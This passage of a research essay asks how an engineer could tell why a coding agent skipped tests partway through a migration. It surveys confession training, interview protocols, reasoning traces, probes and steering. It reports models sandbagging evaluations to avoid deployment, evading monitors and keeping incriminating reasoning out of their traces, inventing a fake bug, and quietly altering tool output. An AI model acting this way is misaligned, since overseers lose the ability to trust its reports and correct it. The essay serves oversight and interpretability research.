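This advantage was modest in absolute terms and depended on training. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models also struggled to predict features of long outputs, such as stories, and a 40-module migration is much longer than a story.

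The models were predicting behaviour, not explaining it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might answer by internally simulating its response to the hypothetical prompt. A coding agent with this ability could tell the engineer that it would probably skip a slow test in a situation like module 18. It would not need to remember module 18, and it might not know why it would skip the test.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds a useful third comparison, based on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature. The same model and different models also judge the temperature from only the prompt and the finished sentence. If the first judgment is no more accurate than the others, the model needed nothing beyond the text to make it. Including the same model in the second group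 also keeps researchers from mistaking its familiarity with its own style for knowledge of what happened when it wrote that particular sentence.

### Training models to confess

The experiments above test abilities that models mostly picked up without training for self-report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report honestly. After GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, a system message asked it for a second output, the confession. The confession had to list the instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the original answer.

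In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI reports that almost all these failures occurred when the model was genuinely confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised its mistake.

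In theory, admitting a violation is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. To test this, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) extended the idea to agents by training them to call a reporting tool when they misbehaved covertly.

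Confession training could make agents much more likely to report drift, but it does less to explain why they drifted. Asking an agent to list every instruction and check each one also reminds it of those instructions, so an agent that had forgotten the tests could confess as fully as one that had deliberately skipped them. If compaction had deleted the promise, neither the list nor the confession would include it.

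Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a model that admitted what it had done but not why. Like DeepSeek R1 in Aditya and Gerson's study, it had deliberately given wrong answers on a test where scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Training made confessions more complete on most tests, but on this one they seemed to get worse. The researchers read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. The coding agent's equivalent would be "I did not run the suite after module 17", which is true and helpful but fits all three explanations.

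Barak and colleagues argue that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor, because it can draw on the internal states behind its original answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's. Until someone does, an accurate confession may show only that the model read the records carefully.

### An interview protocol

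An engineer can learn more from the agent's answers by asking separate forks different questions and comparing the results. One group of forks should start from the same saved point as the behavioural tests, just before the lapse, and a second group just after the agent has opened module 19. Each fork should answer only one question, because every question changes the context for the next. About 20 forks per question would give a rough idea of how much the answers vary.

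The opening question should not mention tests. Before the lapse, the engineer could ask, "What will you do next, and what are you taking into account?" Afterwards, the engineer could ask, "What have you just done, and is anything outstanding?" Either question gives an agent that has the tests in mind a chance to mention them. If the agent leaves them out, that is more informative than if it mentions them, because even an open question may prompt a review of its plans that it wouldn't otherwise have made.

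Other forks should receive questions that name the goal, with recall, endorsement and reasons kept apart:

- **Recall:** "What did you say at the start about checking each module?"
- **Endorsement:** "Should you run the full suite on module 18 before going on, or is it fine to go on without it?"
- **Reasons:** "What counts for and against running the suite on module 18?"

The engineer should reverse the order of the two options in half of the endorsement questions, in case the agent tends to pick whichever comes last. In forks after the lapse, the question about reasons should be "Why did you go on to module 19?", because this wording doesn't imply that the choice was wrong.

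The same questions should then go to a different model that has only the log, and to a fresh copy of the agent's own model that reads the log as a document about some other agent. The log is presented to the copy this way because a model may defend work simply for carrying its own name. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's tendency to stick to a visible earlier answer disappeared when they attributed that answer to another model.

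| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Open question and question that names the tests | Whether the goal comes up unprompted or only on cue |
| Recall and endorsement | Whether the agent agrees with the promise or can merely repeat it |
| Before and after the lapse | What skipping the test, and anything the agent wrote about it, added to the answers |
| The agent and a different model with the log | Whether the agent's account contains anything an outsider would not infer |
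| The agent and its own model reading the log as another's | The effect of presenting the work as the agent's own |

Suppose that, before the lapse, only 2 of 20 forks mention tests in reply to the open question, but all 20 recall the promise when the engineer asks about it and 19 endorse it. This favours forgetting, because the agent rarely considered the promise on its own but could recall it and agreed with it when reminded.

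If 17 of the 20 questioned forks mention the tests unprompted and judge that they should run them next, while most unquestioned forks skip them, that is better evidence of akrasia than any answer given afterwards. It is not conclusive, because the question may have produced the judgement, and the unquestioned forks may never have made it. The engineer can let the questioned forks continue after they answer. If they then run the tests, stating the judgement has probably turned it into a commitment.

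If the agent changed its mind, an argument against testing or a plan to compile instead should show up before the lapse. If the argument appears only in forks that have already opened module 19, the agent probably produced it to fit what it had done, and the forks from before the lapse are the better guide to what it thought at the time.

All the forks in a group start from the same state, so if they give eight different reasons for moving on to module 19, the agent had probably not settled on any one of them. If they all give the same reason, it may have been the agent's real reason or just the obvious inference from the log, and the outside model helps distinguish the two.

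If the outside model gives a different explanation, the engineer still has to find out which is right. Agreement does not prove that the agent was guessing, since the obvious explanation is often correct. The engineer can test both explanations with further forks. If the agent says it stopped testing because the suite was slow, and the outside model says it was copying its recent steps, the engineer can speed up the suite and see whether testing resumes. The agent has shown some privileged knowledge only if, over many cases, its explanations predict such results better than the outside model's.

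The protocol also needs a check for confabulation, which the engineer can borrow from choice-blindness experiments. In a migration where the agent tested every module, the engineer asks, "Why did you stop testing after module 17?" The right answer is that it didn't stop. If the agent apologises and offers a reason, its reasons for real lapses deserve little weight. The engineer should also follow *Aligning to Illusions* and give some forks a correct description of the work, along with pressure to reconsider it. This is to show whether the agent believes the false description or merely avoids contradicting the user.

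The engineer should start another group of forks just before the closing report and ask each one, "What should the user know about how you checked the modules?" If these forks usually disclose the missing tests but the reports from unquestioned forks usually omit them, the agent could have reported the gap but did not do so unprompted. It may have been concealing the gap or may not have thought to mention it. If even the questioned forks claim that the agent tested all 40 modules, although the log in their context shows 17, their claim is false, but the engineer still has to work out whether the agent misread its record or lied.

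## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal states

An agent writes a reasoning trace before acting and without being asked about the tests, unlike an answer it gives in an interview. If the engineer can read the trace from module 18, it is the obvious place to look for the agent's reasons. If the model's weights are open, the engineer can also examine the internal states behind the trace.

### What the trace should contain at module 18

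If an agent forgot the tests, its trace should contain no mention of them between its last edit to module 18 and its first edit to module 19. It might read, "Module 18 is done. Module 19 handles payments, so I'll start with the imports." If the agent changed its mind, the trace should show it weighing whether to keep running the tests and settling on a new plan, as in "The suite is slow and has found nothing, so I'll compile each module instead." If the agent was weak-willed, the trace should show it acknowledging the rule and then acting against it, as in "I should run the suite here. On to module 19."

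If a trace ends in a new plan, the engineer can check whether the agent's later commands match it. The trace that suggests weakness of will is more ambiguous. "I should" may only repeat what the user wants. The agent may also have planned to test modules 18 to 20 together, or forgotten the tests as it wrote the next sentence.

How much we can infer from a trace that doesn't mention the tests depends on whether the agent usually mentions them. If the traces for the first 17 modules all contain a line such as "Now the test suite" just before the command, the lack of one at module 18 suggests that the tests had dropped out of the agent's reasoning. But if the agent ran the tests for all 17 modules without mentioning them, the lack of a mention at module 18 means very little.

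### Why a trace can omit what drove the action

A model may have largely settled on an action before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool. They recorded each model's internal states just before it began its reasoning trace and trained a simple classifier to predict the decision from them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored over 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Its prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

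The researchers then pushed the internal states towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play a song, but its only tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The researchers used language models to compare the traces and found that the reasoning often rationalised a reversed decision.

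Reasoning didn't protect Qwen from the push. On one benchmark, among cases where Qwen would not otherwise have called a tool, the push made it call one 62% of the time when it reasoned first and 29% of the time when it didn't. But the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote its trace, so the reversals do not show that the state before reasoning fixed the outcome by itself. They also do not show how often a model rationalises without interference.

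Other models seem to decide as they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. It found that for most of the reasoning trace, a classifier could predict the decision only slightly better than was possible from the text alone, but near the end its score rose to 0.976. When the model ran without reasoning, a classifier could already predict the decision from the prompt, with a score of 0.997.

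The timing may also depend on the kind of mistake. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that signs of an unnecessary tool call in Qwen3-4B were weak before reasoning and much clearer at the end. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks real cases above false alarms, rose from 0.083 to 0.676. Failures to make a necessary call were much easier to detect before reasoning began, with average precision of 0.81 to 0.93. The coding agent's lapse was a missing call, so it may already have been likely when the agent's trace at module 18 began.

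### Traces from the newest models

A model may also keep information out of its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

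These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, whereas nobody gave the coding agent that instruction. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, which include conditions where testers do nothing to encourage evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline appeared at most output lengths.

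OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Skipping a test needs little reasoning, and an agent that wanted to conceal the decision could just leave the tests out of its trace. A trace that doesn't mention the tests at module 18 is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting if it comes from a model like Astra than if it comes from a model whose traces usually reveal its misbehaviour.

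Future models may write down even less. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so they can do more computation before producing a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts who worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

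### Reading a goal with a probe

One such method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word (a token) as a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the network update. The engineer could build a probe for the testing rule as follows:

1. Collect several hundred migrations, half with the rule and half with another rule of similar length.
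2. Record the internal state *x* at the same layer and point in each run, such as just after the last edit to a module.
3. Train the classifier to calculate the probability that the rule was present, using the formula *p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*). Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Test the classifier on migrations it has not seen, including some with different programs and different wording.
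5. Apply it to the state at module 18 in the run where testing stopped.

A high probe score on the new migrations can mislead because the promise is still in the context, and the probe may only detect that the model has read certain words. Comparing the probe with a second classifier that sees only the text helps check for this. In *Why2Speak*, this text baseline scored 0.621 when the probe scored 0.997, so the probe was detecting much more than the wording.

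The probe may also detect what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for a model's final answer performed at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. A probe applied just before the agent types the test command could detect the command instead of the goal. The same problem might explain part of the late rise in *Why2Speak* and *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. It is less of a problem for Esakkiraja and colleagues' early probe, because the model still had to write its whole trace before acting. But that probe might have detected a type of request, such as one with no suitable tool, which would predict the decision even if the model had not yet made it.

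If the probe finds the testing rule at module 18, the agent's internal states contained the rule, but the agent may not have used it. If the probe doesn't find the rule, the model may still represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

### Goals and plans inside agents

Few studies have probed agents for their goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved one step at a time through a grid with walls towards a goal square. Their probes of the model's internal states recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The internal states held more information about the map and the longer plans before the model reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

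The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the map the probes recovered, which suggests a way to identify honest mistakes. An agent that walks away from the goal but towards the goal's location on its internal map is still pursuing the goal. Likewise, a coding agent that tests the wrong copy of a program might represent that copy as the right one.

Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Probing the agent's internal states at those moves could show whether it had lost its representation of the goal square or still had it and moved towards the key anyway.

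These results provide little evidence about forgetting over a long task, because the model received the entire grid, including the goal, before every move. The researchers chose this design partly to keep memory from affecting the results. To study drift, an experimenter would have to state the goal once and probe for it at intervals as other material accumulated.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a case closer to drift, in which biased memories lead an agent to fill in a tool call wrongly. The researchers wrote the beginning of the call for Llama-3.3-70B, stopped just before the value that would determine whether it drifted, and examined the model's internal states at that point. The biased memories pushed those states in the same direction as an explicit bias and drew the model's attention away from the parts of the context that mattered for the task. Gamage proposed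 a similar shift of attention to explain why agents stop following rules, but did not measure it. This study measured the shift with stored memories, not over a long session.

### Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether behaviour changes too. A common method is to average the model's internal states over runs with the feature of interest, and separately over runs without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, *v*. The experimenter replaces each state *h* with *h* + α*v* as the model runs, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.

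In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence determines when it declines to answer. They first asked models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

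To test causation, the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states they could change. They calculated a direction in those states from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then shifted the states along it on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

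The change in abstention is large, but the 67.1% figure should be read with caution. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the direction could include an inclination to answer as well as confidence that an answer is right. Their measure of changed confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain.

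In a similar experiment on the coding agent, the engineer would remove the representation of the rule in runs where the agent is about to test. If testing stops, the agent had been using that representation. In the run where the agent departed from the rule, the engineer would strengthen the representation or restore it from an earlier module. If testing resumes, a weakened representation may have caused the lapse, although the change could also work like a reminder and strengthen the agent's resolve.

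The third part measures whether the rule had any influence on the departure. Just before the agent opens module 19, the engineer would record the probability that it runs the tests instead, then remove the representation of the rule and measure again. If the probability drops from 20% to 1%, the rule was influencing the choice even though the agent didn't follow it. If it stays at 20%, that representation had no measurable influence at that point, which favours forgetting as the explanation. The rule might still have affected the choice earlier in the trace, or through a representation that the engineer did not find, so the engineer should repeat the test at several points.

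The direction must also represent the goal, not just an impulse to type the test command. In Bratman's account, an intention shapes other decisions, so strengthening a direction that represents the goal should also make the agent look up the command for the full suite and avoid migrating five modules at once. If strengthening it only makes the agent type the test command more often, the direction probably represents the impulse.

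### Knowledge that a model contains, uses or reports

Orgad and colleagues trained probes that detected a model's errors better than the model's own verdicts did, so the model contained information about its errors that its verdicts did not reflect. They also found that a model may encode the right answer but consistently give a wrong one, so it may not use the information it contains. Agolli notes that the probes transferred poorly from one set of questions to another, and that most of their success on new sets could be achieved from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

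The abstention experiments show that a model's self-report can contain useful information about what drives its behaviour and still be incomplete. Kumaran and colleagues separately prompted each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Gemma's internal states held more information about confidence than either the ratings or the probabilities.

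Both studies used short questions to which the researchers knew the right answer, and the model had nothing to remember. Neither shows that an agent contains, uses or can report a goal it accepted hours earlier, but they do show why an engineer should measure these three things separately.

### Whether the goal was available to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more direct measure of what a model could report. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the words a model produces, immediately or later, and averages this effect over 1,000 varied texts. It then ranks words by how strongly a particular state disposes the model to say them. If "tests" ranked highly at module 18, the idea was probably available to the agent even if its trace never mentioned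 it.

To check that the lens detects what a model can report, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. "Soccer" ranked highly just before the model answered. When they replaced the representation of "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part held only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

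A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet continued a passage with fixed line lengths and broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Changing those numbers changed its answer, but a similar change had no effect on where it broke the lines. Similarly, an agent might test every module out of habit without "tests" appearing in the lens.

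This result also resembles cases where an agent ignores a rule but can quote it on request. In both cases, the question can make information reportable that was not reportable a moment earlier. The resemblance is only partial, because Sonnet was already using the line length when nobody asked about it, whereas a forgotten rule has no influence.

The lens may also help explain how an agent loses a rule that is still in its context. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any one time. When a list switched from animals to colours, the colours soon displaced the animals. A stream of compiler errors might displace the testing rule in the same way. This is a conjecture, since the experiments used word lists, not long tasks.

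A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the action. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether Sonnet had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Sonnet name the wrong language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. So a goal's appearance in the lens can suggest that the agent could have reported it, but the engineer needs a causal test to show that the agent used it.

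The lens might be most useful for detecting concealment. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one to present as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another audit, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so, and "secret" appeared in the lens immediately after the wrong output. If words like these appeared while the coding agent wrote its closing report, an innocent omission would be less likely. But these are selected examples, and in the second, the system prompt had already described tool calls as private.

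The lens also has technical limits. It mostly finds concepts that the model can express in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. For example, the readout "tests", "skip" and "module" could come from an agent that has decided to skip the tests or from one that is determined not to. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts.

### The search for a marker of endorsement

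Even if the engineer shows that the testing rule influenced the agent at module 18, they would still need to know whether the agent endorsed the rule to tell a change of mind from weakness of will. No established marker distinguishes endorsing a goal from representing that someone else wants it. When the rule is present, the user may want the tests, the agent may have promised to run them, and the agent may think they are worth running. A probe trained on migrations with and without the rule could have learned to detect any of these, so it wouldn't show whether the agent endorsed the rule.

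The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When the model had a clear preference, they wrote the opposite choice into its answer, and the word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they wrote in the model's preferred choice, a factual error, or a choice that was plainly wrong for someone else, such as more expensive food for a cost-of-living campaigner. It was also much weaker in the version of the model from before it was trained as an assistant.

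The model rarely voiced this objection, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the choice it had not made. In doing so, it acted against an internal reaction specific to its own preferences. But this is not weakness of will, because the researchers made the choice for it and there is no evidence that it judged arguing for that choice to be wrong.

The experiment also leaves open whether "BUT" marks endorsement or only a difference between the text and what the model would normally say. The campaigner example shows that the reaction is not to just any mismatch between a person and a choice, but it does not test cases where someone else wants the model itself to do something. The researchers do not report removing the "BUT" representation to see whether anything changed.

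Another result shows why a negative reaction isn't enough. The researchers told the model not to think about a subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The subject usually appeared in the lens anyway, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials. When they told the model to think about the subject, such words never appeared. The model had no obvious reason of its own to avoid thinking about the bridge, so this reaction could easily reflect the user's wish. The researchers also haven't shown that the failure itself causes the reaction.

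A model's internal representations of norms can affect its behavior. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions on tasks where it had to report on fabricated bugs. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Removing the ethical concepts that the training had made more prominent in the lens raised the score to 0.22, so the model was using those concepts even when nobody asked about them. The training might have led it to endorse the principles, or only to represent more strongly what Anthropic expects of it.

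A marker of what the agent endorses would have to behave differently from a representation of what the user wants when the two differ. The table lists some possible cases.

| Situation | Marker of endorsement | Representation of the user's wish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that compiling catches every fault the tests would, but the user still wants tests | Weakens | Stays the same |
| The user no longer minds whether the agent tests, but the tests are as useful as before | Stays the same | Weakens |
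| The agent has skipped a test and nobody will check | Predicts that the agent will go back or record the gap | Predicts this less well |

An assistant may endorse a rule because the user wants it, which makes its endorsement hard to distinguish from a representation of her wish. If the coding agent judges that it should do whatever the user asks, both will survive the first case and weaken in the second. To separate them, the experimenter needs someone whose wishes the agent understands but has no reason to follow, such as the manager of an unrelated project who wants every module tested. A representation of the manager's wish should appear, but endorsement of the rule should not.

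The marker would also have to affect what the agent does. Strengthening it should make the agent defend the tests, plan for them and fill gaps in them, without changing its beliefs about what the user wants. The marker should also work on tasks and rules that researchers did not use to find it, and predict the agent's conduct better than the agent's reasoning trace or answers do. If researchers searched thoroughly and found no such marker, that would support the objection that models do not endorse the norms they state.

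To diagnose akrasia at module 18, the engineer would need to find the marker when the agent opened module 19 and show that the agent skipped the test intentionally. The marker should also keep its strength as the suite gets slower and the agent skips more tests. If it weakens before the agent moves on, the agent has probably changed its mind, even if its trace still contains "I should run the suite."
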